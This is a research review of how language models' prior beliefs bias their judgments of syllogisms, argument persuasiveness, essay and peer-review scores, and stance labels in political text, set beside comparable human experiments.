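A perfect system scores 100, and at least nine teams achieved this on the basic subtask. Among imperfect systems, however, one with more errors can score higher. The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) includes two systems that got only one of 191 answers wrong, an accuracy of 99.48 percent, yet scored 57.68 each. A system with four wrong answers scored 95.81 because its errors fell almost evenly across the four groups, which gave it a content effect of only 0.02.

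Kartáč and colleagues, who entered the competition themselves, found that a single error would cost a perfect system more than 15 points even with a sample of 1,000. Their earlier estimate of the content effect that chance alone produces comes from this formula, where *a* is the system's accuracy (from 0 to 1) and *N* is the number of arguments in each group:

Expected content effect ≈ 200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

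Gemini 3 Flash appears to be the newest commercial model with published results on such a test. Muhamad and colleagues asked it for direct verdicts and found an accuracy of 98.43 percent and a content effect of 2.13 points. The formula predicts a content effect of about 2.0 points for an unbiased system with that accuracy, so the result is not evidence of leakage. However, the test had only 191 arguments, too few to rule out a small amount. Stronger models have come out since.

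Some of the remaining answers marked as errors may be correct. Muhamad and colleagues attribute one of Gemini's mistakes to plausibility bias. The premises are that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. The conclusion is true, but it also follows from the second premise if bikes exist, which the competition assumes. The official label is "invalid" because a standard syllogism has a linking term that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, and this argument has none. Kartáč and colleagues list a nearly identical argument about birds among the ambiguous cases in the data. They also traced 10 of their system's 21 errors on 500 training examples to incorrect labels. In one of these examples, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that all birds are flightless. The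 argument was labeled "invalid" although it is valid and has a false conclusion. They saw no such labeling mistakes in the test set.

### Replacing the words with symbols

Several of the best systems avoided the content effect by removing the content. Muhamad and colleagues' method, applied to the argument about eagles, works like this:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the three terms and replaces them with letters in order of appearance. Birds become A, things that can swim become B, and eagles become C.
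2. The model rewrites the argument in standard sentences: "All A are B. All C are A. All C are B."
3. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, identifies the type of each sentence and the position of the linking term, here A.
4. The program looks up this combination in a table of the 24 valid forms. It is there, so the program answers "valid."

With this method, Gemini's score rose from 98.43 percent to 100 percent, with no content effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also reached a perfect score by extracting the form and looking it up. The method can fail if the terms are replaced incorrectly. Muhamad and colleagues describe a French version of an argument about dogs, poodles and canines, in which "chien" stood for both dogs and canines. That left only two terms, so the program rejected a valid argument. Translating the arguments into English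 beforehand solved the problem.

Kartáč and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof, instead of a table. A small model, Qwen3 4B, translated each sentence into a logical formula, and another program converted the formulas into the prover's notation. The prover has no built-in assumption that birds or eagles exist, so the team added statements that they do. The prover then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

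They removed parts of this system to see which step mattered. On the 500 training examples, the full system was 96 percent accurate, with a content effect of 2.3 points. When Qwen3 4B judged the original English arguments itself, its accuracy was 84 percent and its content effect was 14.7 points, about four times what their formula predicts from chance. When it translated the arguments into formulas and then judged the formulas itself, its accuracy was only 79 percent and its content effect was 20.2 points.

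Logical notation alone therefore does not prevent the content effect. One likely reason is that these formulas still named their terms with ordinary words such as "computer," so the model could recognize the argument's subject. Small models may also be bad at reading formulas. Abi Akl and colleagues trained Flan-T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, on the competition's syllogisms. It was 90 percent accurate with English and 61 percent accurate with logical formulas, and its content effect rose from 10 to 31 points.

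Because the table and the prover contain no information about eagles, the model doesn't have to set aside its beliefs to reach the verdict. But it still has to set them aside to translate "All birds can swim" faithfully, without weakening it to "some birds," just as it would to write a good summary. Qwen3 4B did this well. Of the full system's 31 errors on the training examples and the test set, Kartáč and colleagues attribute only six clearly to the method, all caused by incorrect translations. In the one they describe, the error was unrelated to belief: the model treated "noncomputer" as a new term instead of as the negation of "computer."

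Some teams removed the content only during training, which is closer to bracketing because the trained model still has to read real words and ignore what they suggest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms whose terms they had replaced with abstract placeholders. The model then judged the competition's ordinary English arguments with 96.34 percent accuracy and a content effect of 2.15 points, less than the roughly 3 points expected by chance. The same base model had the largest content effect of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. The two studies used different data, but the contrast suggests that training can remove a strong content effect. Li and colleagues list prompting and structured chain of thought among their negative results.

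Shaikh and colleagues trained a text classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, including some with meaningless terms, and it achieved a perfect score. This is impressive engineering but weak evidence that a model can set aside its beliefs. The classifier doesn't write text, so nobody can ask it whether eagles swim, and it is unclear whether it has a belief to set aside. Neither result shows that a model trained on syllogisms will also ignore its beliefs when it analyzes an editorial.

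This distinction may not matter to users who need to know whether an argument is valid, and the symbolic method is the safer choice for them wherever it applies, but it applies to few texts. It could easily handle the last three sentences of the Great Wall passage, but not the concession to the skeptics or the question about the country road, and much of the passage's persuasive force comes from those two parts.

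### Harder arguments

A model like Gemini 3 Flash gets nearly every simple syllogism right, so detecting any remaining influence of belief will take harder problems. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested reasoning about obligations and permissions, such as the inference from "you must answer" to "you may answer," and compared it with reasoning about what is certain or possible. They filled each pattern with content that agreed with common sense, content that contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children," and invented words. The invented words are a valuable control because a model can have no prior belief about an obligation to "flibbertigibbet." They can show whether agreeable content helps a model, disagreeable content hurts it, or both.

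Content effects appeared in both kinds of reasoning, but the models also had trouble with the logic itself. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic inferences, including the one from obligation to permission. Some of the errors therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than leakage of the models' beliefs into their judgments. In the syllogisms, negation affected difficulty more than validity did, which is another reason to be careful with experiments that reverse a claim by adding "not."

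Moral content also makes the results harder to interpret. Standard deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation) allows the inference from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter ..." Most people find this odd because the conclusion seems to offer a choice that the original instruction did not. A model that rejects the inference may be following ordinary English, in which case counting its answer as an error would mistake a disagreement about meaning for an effect of belief. A model might also reject a valid inference involving the sentence about caring for children because accepting it looks like approving of neglect.

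*DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which general rules have exceptions and a conclusion may have to change when new information arrives. It found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The models were supposed to revise their beliefs rather than ignore them, so the study does not test bracketing, but the Qwen3-32B result suggests that reasoning before answering also helps with tasks other than syllogisms.

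## Rating the persuasiveness and quality of matched arguments

A syllogism is either valid or invalid, but there is no answer key for how persuasive an essay is, so researchers compare scores with each other. They write two texts that argue equally well for opposite claims, or they show one text to judges who disagree about its claim. If the scores differ, the quality of the writing can't be the reason. Psychologists have used such comparisons for decades and found that people's ratings depend partly on whether they agree with the claim.

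### How people rate political arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) asked participants how true they thought eight political claims were, such as "Abortion should be legal." The participants then rated the quality of one short argument about each claim. Hedrih (2025) describes the study's three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

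In Experiment 1, good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, such as how much higher the gun homicide rate is in the United States than in similar countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as argument quality did.

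Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think that those beliefs were supposed to matter. Half the participants in Experiment 2 therefore rated the arguments first, but the order made no difference.

Experiment 3 had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and added arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the contradictory argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Because the two groups preferred opposite versions, a small difference between the texts cannot explain the result.

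The factor of three is less stable than the effect. It compares the difference in ratings between people at opposite ends of the belief scale with the difference between two particular kinds of argument, so it depends on how bad the bad arguments are. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, ran a similar experiment with 152 participants and 75-word arguments. Each step on the 7-point belief scale changed the quality rating, on a 6-point scale, by about 0.325 points. The six steps from one end to the other make a difference of about 1.95 points, compared with 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority. By these figures, someone with the strongest possible belief would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side.

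Instructions don't seem to stop beliefs from affecting ratings. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) told 112 participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Belief still moved the ratings by 1.2 points, while argument quality moved them by 0.68. One possible explanation they tested is that an argument readers agree with might remind them of other supporting facts, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later misremember those facts as part of the text, but a surprise memory test did not show this consistently.

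In the 2024 and 2025 replications, belief shifted ratings of better and worse arguments by about the same amount. Belief therefore seems to change how generously people rate arguments more than it reduces their ability to tell good ones from bad. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the effect outside the United States too, in 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

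### A sentence and its negation

Zahraei and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to language models. Their collection, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some of the arguments are single sentences that offer no support. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and called it dangerous and scientifically unfounded. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, calling it "highly persuasive due to its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus," though the sentence cites neither. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, so the model scored the false sentence correctly but overrated the true one by five points.

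The human raters presumably also believed that bleach does not cure COVID-19, but their belief did not raise the score. A bare assertion may be an easy case for people because it plainly gives no reasons. The political arguments in the psychology experiments all contained something that could pass for a reason.

Zahraei and colleagues report the average gap for 12 of the models on harmful claims, using the first of four prompts. A positive gap means that the negated claim scored higher than the original.

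| Model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.51 |
| Tulu-3-8B after preference training | 2.44 |
| Tulu-3-8B before preference training | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 |

The averages are smaller than the gap for the bleach sentences, but all are in the same direction. Misinformation can produce larger gaps, up to about 3.4 points in a version of Tulu-3.

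Skilled writing did not reliably overcome the effect. A bare assertion that agreed with a model's training could score 6 or 7 while a well-crafted argument for the other side scored 1 or 2, a difference of at least four points, compared with the half point implied by the human data. The two figures come from different scales and claims, and people might also rate arguments for drinking bleach more harshly than arguments about gun control. Even so, the human results do not suggest that a bias this large is normal.

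The negated sentence is usually the acceptable one, so these gaps may also reflect a reaction to the word "not" or caution about dangerous claims. A later section covers an experiment on a fictional person that avoids part of this problem.

### Essays and debate speeches

A single sentence gives a judge little to assess, so belief might affect ratings of sentences but have little effect on ratings of longer texts. Zahraei and colleagues therefore had seven models score two kinds of longer text, using 200 claims, half misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. In the essay test, the models rated well-written essays that shared a structure but reached different conclusions. In the debate test, two speakers used the same speech structure to defend opposite sides. The researchers also swapped the order of the speakers to make sure that a preference for the first or second speaker did not explain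 the result.

Here are the gaps for harmful stereotypes in the models with published figures for these tests, next to their gaps on single sentences. All numbers are points in favor of the acceptable side.

| Model | Single sentences | Good essays | Debate speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | – | 1.29 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
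| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 2.56 | – | 1.45 |

Gemma, GPT-4o-mini, OLMo and Llama had almost the same gap on single sentences, between 1.57 and 1.86 points, but their gaps on essays ranged from 0.24 to 3.40. A test with bare assertions therefore does little to predict how a model will grade real writing. A full text seems to have given Llama and OLMo something other than the claim to judge. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini penalized the unacceptable conclusion heavily even when the essay was good.

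The essay result can also be read more charitably than the others. An essay that defends a stereotype will probably contain more false premises, which a grader may count against its overall quality, though not against its rhetoric.

One result from Carro and colleagues points the other way. When their AI judge compared pairs of debate arguments, it tended to rate those that went against the debaters' own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs and let them affect its ratings, it should have preferred the arguments that matched those beliefs. However, the debaters wrote new arguments for each side, so the arguments could differ in quality. The debaters may have argued more carefully for positions they did not hold. The comparison also sorts arguments by the debaters' beliefs rather than the judge's, so it is weak evidence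 about whether the judge's beliefs affect its ratings.

### What models write about their scores

Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations that eight models gave for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. They sorted these failures into three types:

- In 1 percent, the model cited specific sources that were not in the text. One model credited the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" with studies by the National Academy of Sciences.
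- In 11 percent, it credited the sentence with unnamed studies, experts or a scientific consensus.
- In 88 percent, it acknowledged that the sentence lacked evidence and gave a high score anyway.

The most common type includes the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act." The model gave it a 6 for presenting a "generally accepted truth," but also wrote that it offered no supporting evidence.

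The 88 percent figure is a share of the bad ratings that the researchers coded, not of all ratings, so it does not mean that models inflate scores 88 percent of the time. It does help rule out the explanation that readers credit an argument with facts it does not contain, which the memory experiment tested in people. Models sometimes do this, but by their own accounts it explains only about 12 percent of the coded cases. In most of the rest, the model had the relevant fact about the text's form available but did not use it. A written explanation may not describe what produced the score, but it does show that the model could detect the missing evidence.

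That makes it more surprising that instructions failed. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed, and none fixed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation. In Tulu-3 before preference training, for example, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 1.76 and 1.99 points with all four.

Nguyen and Salim had much more success with an instruction not to fact-check. But their question, whether the user believes something, has a definite answer, and the instruction specifies which answer to look for. "Judge the rhetoric alone" specifies what to leave out but not what deserves a 2 or a 6. Zahraei and colleagues did not test whether a detailed scoring guide, such as one that caps the score of any text that gives no reasons, would help.

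Zahraei and colleagues report that explicit instructions to separate agreement from quality made the bias worse in 35 to 43 percent of conditions. An instruction with no effect would increase the measured bias in about half of the conditions by chance, so these percentages are better evidence that the instructions did little than that they backfired.

The same caution applies to their finding that asking for explicit reasoning increased bias in 40 percent of conditions on the longer tasks. But one increase is too large to dismiss. OLMo-3-7B's gap on debates about harmful stereotypes grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points when it had to explain its reasoning, and its explanations cited factual accuracy instead of rhetorical structure.

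On syllogisms, reasoning mostly had the opposite effect. This is probably because working through a syllogism step by step determines the verdict, while no series of steps determines a persuasiveness score. A model that reasons about an argument can easily end up discussing whether the claim is true, and then score the text accordingly. If this is right, reasoning should help most when the prompt breaks a rating into questions with definite answers, such as how many reasons the text gives and whether each one bears on the claim.

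### Could the scores be predictions about readers?

Most readers share the models' beliefs about bleach, so the models may have interpreted "How persuasive is this?" as a request to predict how an audience would react.

This could justify the 1 for the false bleach sentence, but not the 6 for the true one. Most readers would already believe that bleach does not cure COVID-19, so the sentence would not persuade them of anything. The 6 at best measures whether readers will accept the claim, not whether the text will change their minds. The experiment with the fictional person also counts against this defense, because readers have no opinions about someone who does not exist, yet training a model on documents about that person still changed its scores.

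The low scores for essays that defend stereotypes are easier to explain as predictions, because many readers would resist such an essay however well it is written. To separate prediction from leakage, researchers would need claims on which the model and the audience disagree, or prompts that name an audience. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, by Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, took a step in this direction by treating an argument's strength and its appeal to a particular person as separate tasks.

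Models are also poor at predicting persuasion when explicitly asked to. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The paper matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's view.

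The study measures agreement with the posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgments on which the model and the poster agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Since half the replies were successful, *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models agreed with the posters about 54 to 59 percent of the time. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share a standard of persuasiveness that differs from that of people on Reddit.

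Some errors may not reflect weaknesses in the models. A poster may have ignored a good reply, or changed their mind only after a longer exchange. The two law graduates who compared legal arguments showed that people also find such predictions difficult. Still, the results make it hard to treat a model's persuasiveness scores as reliable forecasts, except in obvious cases such as the claim about bleach.

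Chen and colleagues also changed the model's point of view. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed "its own" view. In the outside version, it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer. All eight models predicted less persuasion as observers. The most extreme change came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The error rates that the study reports imply the following:

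| Point of view | Successful replies judged persuasive | Unsuccessful replies judged persuasive | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the poster | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| Observing the poster | 24% | 17% | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Changing the role moved the model's signal-detection threshold (*c*) a long way but barely affected its already weak ability to tell successful replies from unsuccessful ones (*d′*). The same model would therefore appear gullible or stubborn depending on the role a study gave it. Across all eight models, the share of replies judged persuasive fell more for replies that used logical argument (about 24 to 26 percentage points) than for those that did not (14 to 20 points).

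Chen and colleagues did not ask the models what they believed about each topic, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement drove the predictions. They did compare posts about facts, values and policies, and found no consistent difference in how well the models matched the posters. If a model's factual knowledge were the main obstacle, the results for posts about facts should probably have differed from the rest.

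The models did weigh some features of form differently from people. They gave less weight than the posters to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. They also favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new. A model can therefore misjudge how persuasive a text is even when its beliefs about the claim play no part.

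### Whether stronger models would do better

Nearly all the models that Zahraei and colleagues list have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gaps in the table are not good estimates for those newer models.

Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. DeepSeek v3.2, by far the largest model whose size is public, has the second-largest gap. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version does about as badly as the 9-billion one, and Qwen2.5-32B does worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Better general ability could still help, as it seems to with syllogisms, where Gemini 3 Flash showed no detectable content effect. But a rating depends on how a model interprets the request as well as on what it can detect, and the weak models could already detect that the evidence was missing. Developers could change that interpretation in either direction during training.

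GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models in Zahraei and colleagues' table, was the best of the eight at predicting persuasion, but only slightly better than guessing. Predicting persuasion is a different skill from judging rhetoric, so this result only suggests that improvement in one area doesn't automatically bring improvement in another.

### Ranking arguments by their place in a debate

Some judgments of argument strength depend only on how arguments relate to each other, so researchers again have an answer key. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which treats a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. In this study, every argument starts with a weight of 0.5. Support raises an argument's score and attacks lower it, but an attack from a weak argument lowers it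 less.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so it keeps its score of 0.5. The attack from C lowers B to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Since B is now weak, its attack lowers A only to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The correct ranking is C, A, B, regardless of the arguments' content.

Sanayei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B the text of each debate without the network and asked them to rank the arguments. On 19 short debates from the website DebatePedia, a plain prompt produced an average rank correlation of 0.11 with the QuAD ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.46, and GPT-4o reached 0.54. The models did worse on longer debates. On the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best prompts reached 0.43 for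 the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the act with 39 and 0.28 for the act with 33.

These four models are old, and the weak results mostly suggest a lack of skill, since arguments' length and position also affected the rankings. But the plain prompt asked about logical strength as well as attacks and support. A model that ranked an argument low because its claim was false would have followed part of the request and still lost points, because QuAD's rankings don't depend on whether claims are true. The study does not report how much of the error came from such rankings. Researchers could measure this by keeping the network of attacks and support fixed and replacing the claims, as logicians keep a syllogism's form and replace its terms.

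The improvement from worked examples fits the idea that reasoning helps when the steps determine the answer. In that condition, the models first had to list which arguments attacked or supported which others. They could then base the ranking on this description of the debate's form instead of a general impression of each argument.

### Essay scoring, writing feedback and peer review

Teachers and journal editors now use models to critique writing, so it matters to a student or scientist defending an unpopular position whether the model can judge the work fairly. Recent research on these tasks offers little direct evidence. Most studies keep a text's position the same and vary its wording or author, so the essay test by Zahraei and colleagues is the closest match to the question.

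Agreement with human graders is a poor substitute for testing a model on matched arguments. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares models' scores with human scores on three collections of essays. Strong open-weight models reached an agreement of about 0.6 on overall scores (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on separate traits was less consistent. The study recommends using a small set of human-graded essays to check whether a model is too harsh or too generous, then correcting its scores. This works if the model is equally harsh on every essay. If it is harsh only on essays that reach a certain conclusion, a single correction will not remove the bias, and comparing its scores with those of human graders who share its opinion will not reveal it.

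Wording can change a score even when the substance stays the same. *Style over Substance?* (2026) asked models to review scientific papers and rewritten versions with equivalent content. The models substantially preferred versions in more confident language, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. This is roughly the reverse of belief leakage, because form changes a judgment that should depend on content. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the writing style of students' answers but not their content, and found a bias that persisted when the prompt told models to avoid it.

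These results matter for building matched pairs because people tend to write more confidently when they defend something they know to be true. If the essay for the true claim uses "clearly" and the essay for the false claim uses "arguably," a model that gives higher ratings to confident writing will appear to be rating the essays on whether their claims are true.

A reviewer can also be influenced by who wrote the paper. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), GPT-4o-mini reviewed identical papers under invented author names from more and less prestigious institutions. This experiment tests for prejudice about the author, which a model could have without any opinion about the paper's claims. Some political results also concern prejudice about the person making the argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) finds that models were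 more willing to adopt the views of left-leaning users than of right-leaning ones, even when the experiment varied the users' stance separately from their politics. Rhetorical strategy had a smaller and less consistent effect. But adopting a view is different from grading the argument for it, since a good critic should be able to rate an argument highly without being convinced by it.

The closest evidence from peer review is about how models score papers on different topics. In the simulations in *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers undervalued papers on negative subjects such as bias, fairness and the limitations of existing methods. Some papers kept receiving low scores even after repeated revision, although human reviewers at a leading machine learning conference had given them middling scores of about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one. Training models to be positive might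 lead them to underrate critical papers, but these papers could also share other weaknesses that models penalize more than people do. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) concludes that earlier work suggests but does not prove that models are biased when they score research quality. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave theoretical biology relatively higher scores than clinical studies, perhaps only because theoretical papers state their originality more openly.

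Materials for a better test already exist. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) had models give feedback on 600 persuasive essays by middle school students, varying the description of the student but not the essay. Half of the students had to argue, correctly, that the "Face" on Mars, a hill that looks like a human face in an old photograph, is a natural landform. Adding equally skillful essays claiming that aliens built it would show whether the feedback depends on the conclusion. Because that claim is harmless, caution would be an unlikely explanation for a low score.

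## Labelling stance, tone and rhetoric in political text

Political scientists have long hired people, called coders, to sort speeches, manifestos and news stories into categories, and many now use language models for this work. They usually want to measure overall patterns, such as the share of speeches in each decade that were hostile to migrants, so a slight but consistent error in the labels can lead to a false finding about history.

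Researchers first write a codebook that defines each label. A model then labels every text, and people label a sample to check the model. The researchers use the model's labels to estimate a share, a trend or a difference between groups.

In *Conflict or Strategy*, Sobhy (2026) used three open-weight language models to label 28,592 French headlines about two populist parties, La France insoumise on the left and the Rassemblement National on the right, and took the majority label for each headline. Under the codebook, the models were to mark a headline as showing conflict only if it contained a verb of confrontation, such as "attaque," directed at a named actor. This rule concerns form, since a headline can report an attack whether or not the target deserved it. Two people labeled 400 of the headlines without seeing the models' answers. The resulting estimate was that 13.8 percent of headlines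 about the left-wing party showed conflict, compared with 8.7 percent for the right-wing party.

Models can label political text well. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025) draws that conclusion about political messages on social media. Benoit et al. (2025) found that averages of several models' estimates of party positions correlated highly with ratings by country specialists. But models also learn a lot about parties in training, so a high correlation doesn't show how much of an estimate came from the manifesto.

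### Adding a party's name to a statement

*The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) reports an experiment measuring this influence in people. Ten coders each read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and labelled each one as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. The researchers removed all party names, then inserted one of four names at random, or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens stand for" instead.

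Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all now outdated. Each model could label all five versions of every statement because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

| Party name added | Change in the models' labels | Change in people's labels |
|---|---|---|
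| Greens (left) | "Positive" up 13.9 points | More positive |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | "Positive" up 6.7 points | None detected |
| People's Party (center-right) | Slightly more negative | None detected |
| Freedom Party (far right) | "Negative" up 17.2 points | More negative |

Party names changed people's labels only for the two outer parties, but changed the models' labels for all four. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. The original study estimated a Green effect of 22 points for people, using a specification that accounts for differences between statements. The same specification gives about 46 points for the models. A calculation that ignores those differences gives only 13.9 points for the models, but many statements are so clear that no party name could change their label. Some of the gap between 22 and 46 points may arise because the models' labels are less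 noisy than those of ten different people, which makes a consistent shift look bigger in this kind of analysis.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) also told the models to ignore the party in *LLMs as annotators*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, but the party names still changed the labels by about as much as without that instruction. Instructions to judge only the rhetoric failed in much the same way when models rated persuasiveness.

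### Leakage or a reasonable inference

A coder can reasonably use the party's name when the task is to work out what the author meant, because the name is good evidence of that. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This is probably a promise of help if it comes from a left-wing party and of restrictions if it comes from a far-right party.

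The results fit this explanation fairly well. Statements that the models had labeled neutral without a party name were especially likely to get a different label when one was added. A repeat of the experiment with 200 Austrian statements on mostly less divisive subjects found no systematic differences between the parties. If the models were simply biased against the Freedom Party, they should have labeled its statements on those subjects more negatively too. Knowledge of where each party stands therefore seems to have changed the labels on immigration.

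If so, the party effect is not belief leakage in the strict sense, because it does not depend on whether the model agrees with the statement, but it can do the same damage. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the Freedom Party has softened its position on immigration. A model that labels its milder statements hostile because of the party's reputation will hide the change. And once a user has told the model to ignore the party, using the name is an error even if the inference drawn from it is sound. Some shifts are also hard to defend as resolving an ambiguity. For example, the OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a "positive" label to "neutral" when the Freedom Party's name appeared.

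There seems to be no direct replication on the leading models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is a 2025 study by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, announced by the University of Zurich. It found that naming a text's source biases how models evaluate the text.

Models have political preferences that could affect their labels. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters write Democratic and Republican articles on the same topics, then choose between them without being told how the articles were produced. Phi-4 chose the Democratic article 76 percent of the time, while Cohere's Command R7B did so 52 percent of the time. These results don't show that the models would mislabel the articles. To test whether preferences affect labels, researchers would have to measure each model's own view of immigration and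 then compare its labels for equally strong statements on both sides, with no speaker named.

### Strong stances and harsh labels

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models, Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six collections of tweets. Each model ran under each of four prompts: a plain one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a "deterministic text-classification function," and one that allowed brief reasoning.

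In one collection of 280 tweets about abortion, human annotators labelled 67.5 percent as opposing abortion, 16.4 percent as supporting it and 16.1 percent as neither. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9 percent as opposing it, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9 percent that way. A researcher relying on any of these models would have reported that a minority of the tweets opposed abortion.

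The prompt affected the estimates, but no prompt fixed the problem. Mistral's estimate ranged from 37.1 percent with the safety prompt to 53.9 percent with reasoning. The higher figure was the best result of any model, but it was still 13.6 points too low. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, point out that most evaluations of models as coders test only one model or configuration, so they cannot detect this kind of variation.

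Low skill explains part of the error. A coder who makes random mistakes will undercount the largest category, because more texts can be wrongly removed from it than wrongly added. But even a model that chose among the three labels at random would label 33.3 percent of the tweets "against", and Zephyr used that label less often. Mistral and Qwen would have had to guess on about 69 percent of the tweets to label only 43.9 percent "against", and their overall scores were too good for that. All three models must also have had some bias away from the "against" label.

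Kotte calls this neutrality bias and suggests that models tend toward answers that look balanced. Belief could produce the same numbers if the models favored legal abortion and were less likely to recognize opposition to it. A model that avoids strong labels should undercount both supporters and opponents, whereas a model that reads opponents uncharitably or inattentively should undercount only opponents. Kotte did not ask the models for their own views or report their estimates for supporters, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

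Anyone who checked only the totals in the hate-speech results would miss that more than a quarter of Zephyr's labels were wrong. Of 500 tweets, people had labeled 215, or 43.0 percent, as hate speech, and Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0 percent. But Zephyr missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 percent of the others. That is 68 errors in each direction, so they canceled out in the total. If the missed tweets had come mostly from one party's supporters and the false alarms from another's, a comparison of the two groups would have been badly wrong.

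Mistral estimated 75.2 percent and Qwen 70.6 percent on the same tweets. The signal-detection measures introduced earlier help explain why the models differ so much. Kotte's error rates imply the following:

| Model and label | Harmful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, hate speech | 68.4% | 23.9% | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, hate speech | 94.9% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |
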